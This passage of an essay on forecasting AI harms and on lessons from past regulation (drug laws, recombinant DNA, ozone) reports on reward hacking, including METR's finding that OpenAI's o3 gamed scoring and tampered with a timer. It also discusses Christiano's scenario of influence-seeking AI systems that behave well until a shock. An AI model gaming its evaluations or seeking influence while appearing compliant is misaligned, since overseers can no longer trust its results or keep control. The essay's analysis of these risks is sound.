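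In a scenario exercise, people act out their response to an invented event. The main finding of Richard Clarke's 1998 Learjet exercise was that nobody had the authority to act. Such exercises are better at finding gaps in a response than at showing what will happen, because vivid detail distorts people's sense of probability. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another group to estimate the chance of a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

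### What earlier warnings got right

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five kinds of accident that a learning system might cause. One of them is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might disable its vision instead of cleaning.

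By December 2016, OpenAI had a clear example of a program gaming its score. It had trained the program to collect points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In 2025, frontier models were doing the same thing on realistic tasks. METR, which tests such models, reported that June that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research problems. In one case, it tampered with the timer that measured its program's speed.

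This was a good forecast, though the failure was not new. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, and some of them grew tall and just fell over. The 2016 paper also gave no dates or probabilities, so no one can judge how accurate it was about timing. It did suggest a practical way to get a warning, which was to deliberately leave a loophole in a system's environment and stop the system if it used the loophole.

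People who feared deepfakes in the 2024 elections could say both when the harm would happen and how. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and was particularly worried about AI and the coming elections. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

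Little happened on the scale people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that political falsehoods succeed because people want to believe them, so crude fakes are good enough.

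Preparation might explain some of the difference. In February 2024, US regulators ruled that unsolicited calls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and twenty technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. No one can know what would have happened that year without these measures, but they probably do not explain most of the difference, because free tools for making fakes remained easy to get.

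The people who warned about deepfakes were right that convincing fakes would become cheap, but the policy debate concentrated on voters when women and company finance departments were in more danger. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of which were pornography made without the subject's consent. In early 2024 fraudsters used a video call full of deepfaked colleagues to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

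### A harm that policymakers largely missed

Emotional dependence on chatbots received little attention in the main policy debates until people had been harmed. The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required chatbots to disclose that they were machines, which does little to help users who are attached to a chatbot despite knowing this. The declaration that governments signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Italy's data protection authority was one exception. In February 2023 it acted against Replika, a companion app, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

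In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. By then, parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots.

Warnings about how people respond to chatbots are about as old as chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she soon asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that even short exposure to the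 program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Researchers at DeepMind warned in 2021 that people might treat a humanlike language model as a person and trust it too much.

People had foreseen the mechanism, but nobody had described it in a way that a regulator could use. There was no measure of dependence, no level at which someone had to investigate, and usually no official responsible for doing so. A list of failure modes could have helped if its writers had read beyond the usual subjects of AI policy.

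### Counting the misses as well as the hits

People have published so many warnings that anyone who searches for an old warning after a disaster will usually find one. It will also look better than it did at the time because of *hindsight bias*, which Roese and Vohs (2012) describe as the inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. A policymaker in 2015 would have had to pick out Weizenbaum's remark, which seems prophetic now, from many other worries about computers.

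A fair test takes a dated list of predicted failures and counts how many occurred and how many other failures the list missed. Suppose a group listed 200 possible AI failures in 2016 and 20 of them had occurred by 2026. An article about only those 20 would make the group look brilliant, although 90% of its warnings had not come true so far. If 30 serious failures had occurred in total, the list would have covered two-thirds of them, which might make it well worth having. A regulator needs to know both figures, because it would have to give attention to the 180 other warnings and would be unprepared for the ten failures missing from the list. Nobody seems to have done this count for AI, so reward hacking, deepfakes and emotional dependence can illustrate how warnings turn out but cannot give a success rate.

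Many warnings are also too vague to count as predictions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, complains in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. He says well-known experts have little reason to be clearer because a precise forecast can ruin their reputation.

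How accurate a warning looks also depends on its time limit. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 in 2019, but it looks much more accurate for language models in general, which people have since used to produce both.

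In all these cases, the people who gave the warnings were better at describing the mechanism of harm than at predicting its size, its timing or who would suffer most. A regulator who knows the mechanism still knows what to watch, and can decide how strongly to respond once there is something to measure.

### Failures without a clear beginning

Failures are harder to watch for when they never produce an incident. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described such a case in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable goals, but many things people care about are hard to measure. For example, a police force judged on reported crime can lower that number by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from coming forward. Christiano expects the gap between the numbers and the real goals to widen as AI systems get better at improving the numbers.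 In his scenario, people notice this for a while and fix the measures. Later the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society while the figures still look good. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second half of his essay describes a more abrupt failure. Some systems learn to seek influence, and they behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock causes many of them to fail together. Even in this version, the danger builds up while everything appears to be working.

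*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how a similar outcome could arise without any AI system seeking power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to rely less on people, and institutions then have less reason to look after them. States that live on oil revenue are a familiar comparison, because they can neglect their citizens. Changes in one area also weaken the defences in another, because companies with few human employees can still lobby governments for rules that suit them.

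One objection is that institutions also serve people who contribute little economically. Politicians court pensioners, for example, because pensioners vote. People might also use AI advisers to notice that they are losing influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes give people less influence if AI systems shape what voters believe and run the state that carries out voters' wishes. There is little evidence so far on either side, and the outcome depends on whether AI can replace people in nearly every role.

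A regulator who takes these accounts seriously has to watch trends, such as the share of national income that goes to human labour. This takes a long time. Suppose the share falls by one percentage point a year, while ordinary ups and downs have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of σ = 3 points. After *n* annual figures, the standard error of the estimated trend is

σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

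With five annual figures, the standard error is about 0.95 points, nearly as large as the trend. It takes eight figures for the trend to exceed twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, and by then the share has fallen by seven points. This calculation assumes that each year's fluctuation is independent of the next. In real economies a slump lasts for several years, so the wait would be longer. Even a clear trend would not be enough to identify its cause.

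It is therefore important to choose the measures early and record their starting values. Otherwise each year's figure will seem normal next to the last one. A description of a slow failure should also include what evidence would count against it. This is perhaps even more important than for a sudden failure, because almost any social change can be fitted into a story of gradual decline.

### How accurate are the best forecasters?

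Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of counting only the predictions that came true, because everyone gives numerical answers to the same questions with fixed dates. The most relevant one for AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about many topics.

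By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given them 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent across that question and three AI benchmarks, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

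Superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasters therefore do not underestimate progress in every new technology, so a regulator cannot correct their forecasts by always assuming slightly faster progress.

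Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not beat extending the trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or numbers that change slowly. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' numerical forecasts sometimes miss by so much that their average may not stabilize as more experts are added. The tournament's use of medians gives some protection against this.

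AI capabilities have remained hard to forecast even a few months ahead. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits ten predictions its author made that January about AI capabilities for the year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete looked clearly too low.

AI systems have meanwhile become very good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI programs called bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them, and combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. In spring 2026 the teams answered 99 questions, most of them about the near future, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Each team's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual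 outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means that one team gave the right answer about 18 per cent less probability than the other.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
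| Summer 2024 (Q3) | −11.3 | Yes |
| Autumn 2024 (Q4) | −8.9 | No |
| Early 2025 (Q1) | −17.7 | Yes |
| Spring 2025 (Q2) | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is not statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.935). The teams may still differ in skill, but the bots have clearly improved a great deal in a year. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

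A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It also pointed out that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots "by a large margin", but this is no longer true of the 2026 contests. It objected more convincingly that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, so they reveal little about longer-range forecasts.

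### From short-range questions to rare disasters

There is no good evidence that skill on shorter-term questions carries over to forecasting rare disasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Past accuracy does not settle this disagreement, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on 38 shorter-term questions and their views on any of the long-term risks. Experts had been less wrong about AI benchmarks, which counts slightly in their favour, but there were only four benchmark questions and none tested the ability to forecast a catastrophe.

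Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people for sharing good arguments. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

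The lack of feedback is a basic difficulty, because only an AI catastrophe would quickly settle a disagreement about how likely one is. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 1 per cent. After fifty years without one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only (0.999 / 0.99)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially trusted them equally should still give the second a 39 per cent chance of being right.

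A forecast of whether a disaster will happen also leaves out how bad it would be. The risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues have made this criticism of Tetlock's tournaments. For example, two kinds of AI accident might each have a 1 per cent chance of causing losses above £1 billion. If the losses follow a power law with exponent α (a pattern in which very large losses are rare but not negligible), the average loss among accidents that pass £1 billion is α / (α − 1) billion pounds. With α = 2 this is £2 billion, and with α = 1.1 it is £11 billion. A forecaster could be right about the 1 per cent without knowing which kind of accident it was. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their research was not designed to measure such extremes. They regard better short-range forecasts and planning for disasters as complementary, which seems right and means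 that a regulator needs both.

Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If *A* stands for the reasoning being sound and *X* for the disaster, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

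Suppose a company calculates that its safeguards will fail catastrophically once in a billion uses. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and the risk per use would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is about a thousand times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

Even a sound forecast can make people careless. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that decision-makers who are told an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening may act as though it will not happen, and so take more risks than they would have taken without a forecast.

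Forecasters can be more useful if they break a disaster into steps, some of which people can observe. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Nobody can check the 1.5 per cent, but the experts had named a test that a regulator could run. They also estimated that screening DNA orders and adding safeguards to models would bring the risk back down to 0.4 per cent.

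## When did preparation help regulators of earlier technologies?

Even an accurate forecast is useless unless officials act on it. Before the rules came, people had prepared a draft law on drug safety, a list of dangerous genetic engineering experiments and an outline treaty to protect the ozone layer. The dates show how long each rule then took.

| Event | What people had ready | Rule | Time between them |
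|---|---|---|---|
| US officials learn that Elixir Sulfanilamide is killing patients, October 1937 | A general food and drug bill, in Congress since June 1933 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months |
| A newspaper reveals how narrowly the US avoided thalidomide, July 1962 | A drug bill, in Congress since 1961 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
| Biologists ask colleagues to postpone some genetic experiments, July 1974 | The biologists' own list of those experiments | US research guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
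| British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer, May 1985 | An outline treaty and a plan to negotiate limits by 1987 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |

For comparison, the EU's AI Act was already in draft when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it entered into force 20 months after that release. All four cases in the table ended in a rule, which is partly why historians write about them, so we can't learn from them how often prepared rules go unused.

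*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. If a disaster alone is enough to produce a law, there is little point in preparing. The two American drug laws are a good test of this, because in each case a bill was already waiting when the disaster happened, and it passed afterward.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

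Before 1938 an American company could legally sell a new drug without testing it for safety. In the spring of 1933, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials and three outside lawyers drafted a stronger law, which Senator Royal Copeland introduced on 12 June. David Cavers, one of the lawyers, calls the next five years "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Medicine makers fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising, and apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overrule limits on insecticide residues.

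In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is a poison. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the FDA heard of the first deaths on 14 October and assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the product. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA could seize the product only because it was sold as an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it.

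Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any earlier version of the bill, which it had been considering for four years. Those versions would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing a dangerous drug, but they did not require companies to prove that a drug was safe before selling it. The drafters were supposed to improve the existing system, in which the FDA acted after a violation. Cavers believed that Congress would not have accepted a licensing system, and he doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one.

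Officials knew that untested drugs could seriously harm people, but nobody had put a remedy in the bill. After the deaths, the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another untested drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people.

Soon after the deaths, in a short session at the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a fuller version in the House, and a committee added it to the general bill. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who later drafted amendments to the Act, says in the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the section on new drugs came in "almost accidentally".

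The disaster therefore produced the most important clause, and the pending bill made it part of a complete law with definitions, inspections and penalties. It is less clear that the pending bill saved much time. The Senate passed Copeland's separate bill without debate in May 1938, so Congress might have enacted the safety requirement about as quickly without the rest of the pending bill.

It is also uncertain how much the deaths helped the rest of the bill. The FDA's history says that public outcry pushed the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of its passage, thought that some kind of law had been likely all along and that the public knew very little about the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still asking the FDA what had happened to it. Even after the deaths, the apple growers persuaded a House committee in 1938 to let any one of more than 80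 district courts block a regulation for the whole country. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law than accept this provision, and negotiators from the two houses softened it only in June. The deaths probably made it harder for Congress to drop the bill, but they did not settle disputes unrelated to untested drugs.

### Thalidomide and a law about something else

The 1938 safety clause proved useful after the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell a sedative called thalidomide. FDA historian John Swann explains in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the drug would have gone on sale automatically if the agency had not acted within 60 days. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the company's evidence looked more like testimonials than clinical research, and sent the application back as incomplete. In early 1961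 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, partly because she had studied how drugs pass from a mother to a fetus.

Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide. The United States had about 17. About ten of those occurred because Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental treatment. Kelsey had not predicted these birth defects, but she could stop the drug because Congress had required companies to show that their products were safe after an earlier disaster with a different cause.

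Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been investigating drug prices since 1959. At one hearing, a former drug company executive said that some of the products did not work, and Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required companies to prove their drugs effective. According to Ellenbogen, the health department had been considering such a requirement long before. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it at first.

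The thalidomide disaster changed this only after it was widely publicised. The drug came off the German market in late 1961, and Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. The American press carried only a few reports until Kefauver and his staff leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962. Kefauver had a reason to publicise the disaster because his bill needed a scandal to pass. Both houses of Congress then passed the amendments unanimously, as Time's *Medicine* (1962) reported, and President Kennedy signed them in October. The three months in the table would be nearly eleven if counted from the German withdrawal.

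The 1962 law was largely about a problem other than thalidomide. Swann calls proof of effectiveness its most important provision, but that requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug, though dangerous, worked as a sedative. The existing safety requirement had already kept it off. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) reproduces the FDA's list of ten defects in the old law. The FDA linked only one of them, weak control over experimental drugs, to thalidomide.

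Some parts of the new law did respond to the near miss. Companies had to test drugs on animals before giving them to people, and researchers had to obtain patients' consent. Drugs were no longer approved automatically if the FDA failed to act by a deadline. Lower prices had been Kefauver's main aim, but *Orphans in the Market* points out that Congress had removed most of the measures to increase price competition.

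Legislators passed the 1962 law because of the thalidomide disaster, but most of its content came from proposals that people had developed for other reasons. This can go badly, because legislators in a hurry may pass whatever is available. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that locked drug development into unreliable animal tests. It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice. The criticism has some merit, since animal tests suited the previous disaster much better, and a few simple ones would have exposed the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. But "panic" is a poor description of the effectiveness requirement, which officials had considered for years before the thalidomide disaster.

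### Would drug approval work for AI?

As with drug legislation in 1937 and 1961, legislators have already drafted AI bills, including some that would require licences for AI models. The next shocking incident might help one of these bills pass even if the bill would do little about that kind of incident. Anyone who describes a failure in advance should therefore check whether the current bills would prevent it, since Cavers's verdict on the early drug bills shows that they easily might not.

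Drugs and AI are less alike technically. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why drug approval is workable. A drug is a definite molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same product. Regulators know where to look for most of the harm, such as in the liver, and it would be hard for companies to test or sell a new drug in secret.

Frontier AI lacks much of what makes drug approval work. A customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further after a regulator has approved it, and testers have no settled list of harms to look for. Thieves could also copy and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug on a company's shelf poses little danger to the public. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and a small number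 of large developers would be easier to supervise.

Even with drugs, regulators find it hard to keep learning after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They called the result *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that if they put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, the altered bacteria might escape the lab and spread cancer.

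In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique, signed the letter. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the committee behind the letter had also called for an international meeting. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975.

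They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest microbes (P4). Biological containment had a separate scale, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At its second level, no more than about one cell in 100 million could be expected to survive. The guidelines specified a combination of the two for each kind of experiment and prohibited a few experiments.

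In this case the rules came about almost entirely because the risks had been described, since there had been no disaster. The 23-month delay mattered less than a similar delay would have with a drug already on sale, because scientists had agreed to put off the most worrying experiments while they worked out the rules.

The NIH soon had reasons to relax its guidelines. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The results, published in 1979, showed that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Other studies suggested that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become dangerous. The NIH loosened the guidelines in stages from the beginning of 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

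The original fear now looks mostly like a false alarm, although the early precautions may have prevented some harm. They also made some research harder. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a P4 laboratory. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the whole episode. But the NIH could correct its mistake easily because it had matched the precautions to specific dangers and could revise the guidelines without a new law. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none, and a statute might have stayed in force much longer than the guidelines did.

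A more serious criticism is that scientists wrote the list of dangers themselves. The organisers at Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety and excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that this narrow agenda protected scientists' freedom to regulate themselves, and that the rules were later loosened because of commercial competition as well as evidence.

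Omitting weapons looks particularly bad in retrospect, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop them with genetic engineering. A broader meeting at Asilomar could hardly have stopped this misuse, but the organisers still left it out while concentrating on an accident that apparently never happened. The narrow agenda did let a four-day meeting agree on laboratory precautions. The meeting might have agreed on nothing if it had also tried to settle the future of human genetics.

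Members of the public took part in such decisions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of residents to study it. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work continue with a few extra safeguards.

As with recombinant DNA, many of the people best able to describe AI's dangers work for the organisations that create them. But biologists in 1975 had much less to lose. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company had customers or a product to protect. The NIH could also withhold grants from American laboratories that broke its guidelines. Frontier AI companies depend on investors and customers rather than grants, so a government would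 need another source of leverage, such as its own purchasing or a licensing law.

### Ozone: a correct mechanism and a surprise

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃):

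Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

This description led to rules before anyone had measured the damage. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to act against anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not need to wait for proof. In March 1978, less than four years after the *Nature* paper, federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Sweden, Canada and Norway also restricted them. But spray cans were easy to regulate, because manufacturers had cheap alternatives and some had already switched. Most other countries did much less, and other uses of CFCs kept growing.

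The warning then seemed to weaken. The US National Research Council had estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone, to about 200. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine destroys ozone, but the models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns.

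### What the satellite software did

A NASA satellite had been measuring the same loss. Its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because nobody had seen reliable values that low, but it did not delete them, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, two of the NASA scientists involved. They were correcting a popular story that the software threw the low readings away because the programmers had assumed they were impossible.

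In 1984 the NASA team noticed a large cluster of flagged satellite readings from October 1983 and compared them with ground measurements from the South Pole. The ground station had mistakenly reported about 300 units, which made it seem that the satellite was at fault. The team was preparing to present its results at a conference in August 1985 when the British paper appeared.

The software had done roughly what a good warning system should, and people had looked at the flags. They lost time because their one independent check was faulty. AI developers could lose time in the same way if an alarming test result conflicts with a reassuring one. They would benefit from deciding beforehand who checks the reassuring result, and how soon.

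### The Montreal Protocol

Governments began preparing the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 before a British paper reported the ozone hole in May 1985. That March, they had adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on CFCs but provided for joint research and a procedure for adding binding protocols. They also agreed at the time to aim for a binding protocol by 1987.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on global models and set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because scientists had not yet established its cause. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still influenced negotiators by making a sudden catastrophe seem possible. Both accounts are plausible. Scientists had described the danger before the hole was discovered, which explains why the talks were about chlorine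 and already had a timetable. The hole probably helps explain why governments accepted large cuts even though official estimates of global damage had been falling.

The Protocol's first limits were too weak. They required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. In the mid-1980s CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, was building up in the air by about 4 per cent a year, even though natural processes removed about 1 per cent. Yearly emissions were therefore about 5 per cent of the amount already there. Halving emissions to 2.5 per cent would still have let the total grow by about 1.5 per cent a year. To hold it steady, countries had to cut emissions by about four-fifths.

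The negotiators had made this mistake easy to correct. The Protocol calls for expert assessments at least every four years, after which its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a large majority can decide, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment that countries must ratify. By 1988 scientists had firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine and found smaller losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. In 1990 the members agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. This adaptive regulation did more for the ozone layer than the original limits could have done.

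AI shares some of the features that made it possible to regulate CFCs. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies now train the most capable AI models. But CFC makers could hope to sell substitutes, which made a phase-out easier for them to accept, while an AI company that has to hold back a model may have nothing comparable to sell. The danger from AI is also harder to measure. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, so governments could set limits in tonnes and tighten them as they learned more. The same amount of computing power can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on how developers use it.

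## Why did other early warnings fail?

The preparations for drug safety, genetic engineering and the ozone layer each led to a rule. In other cases, people described a danger correctly, sometimes decades ahead, but very little happened. These warnings failed for different reasons, and a better description would have helped only some of them.

### Three Mile Island: a warning that never reached the operators

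Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started to replace the water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and concluded there was too much water in the system. They cut the emergency flow, and about half of the core melted.

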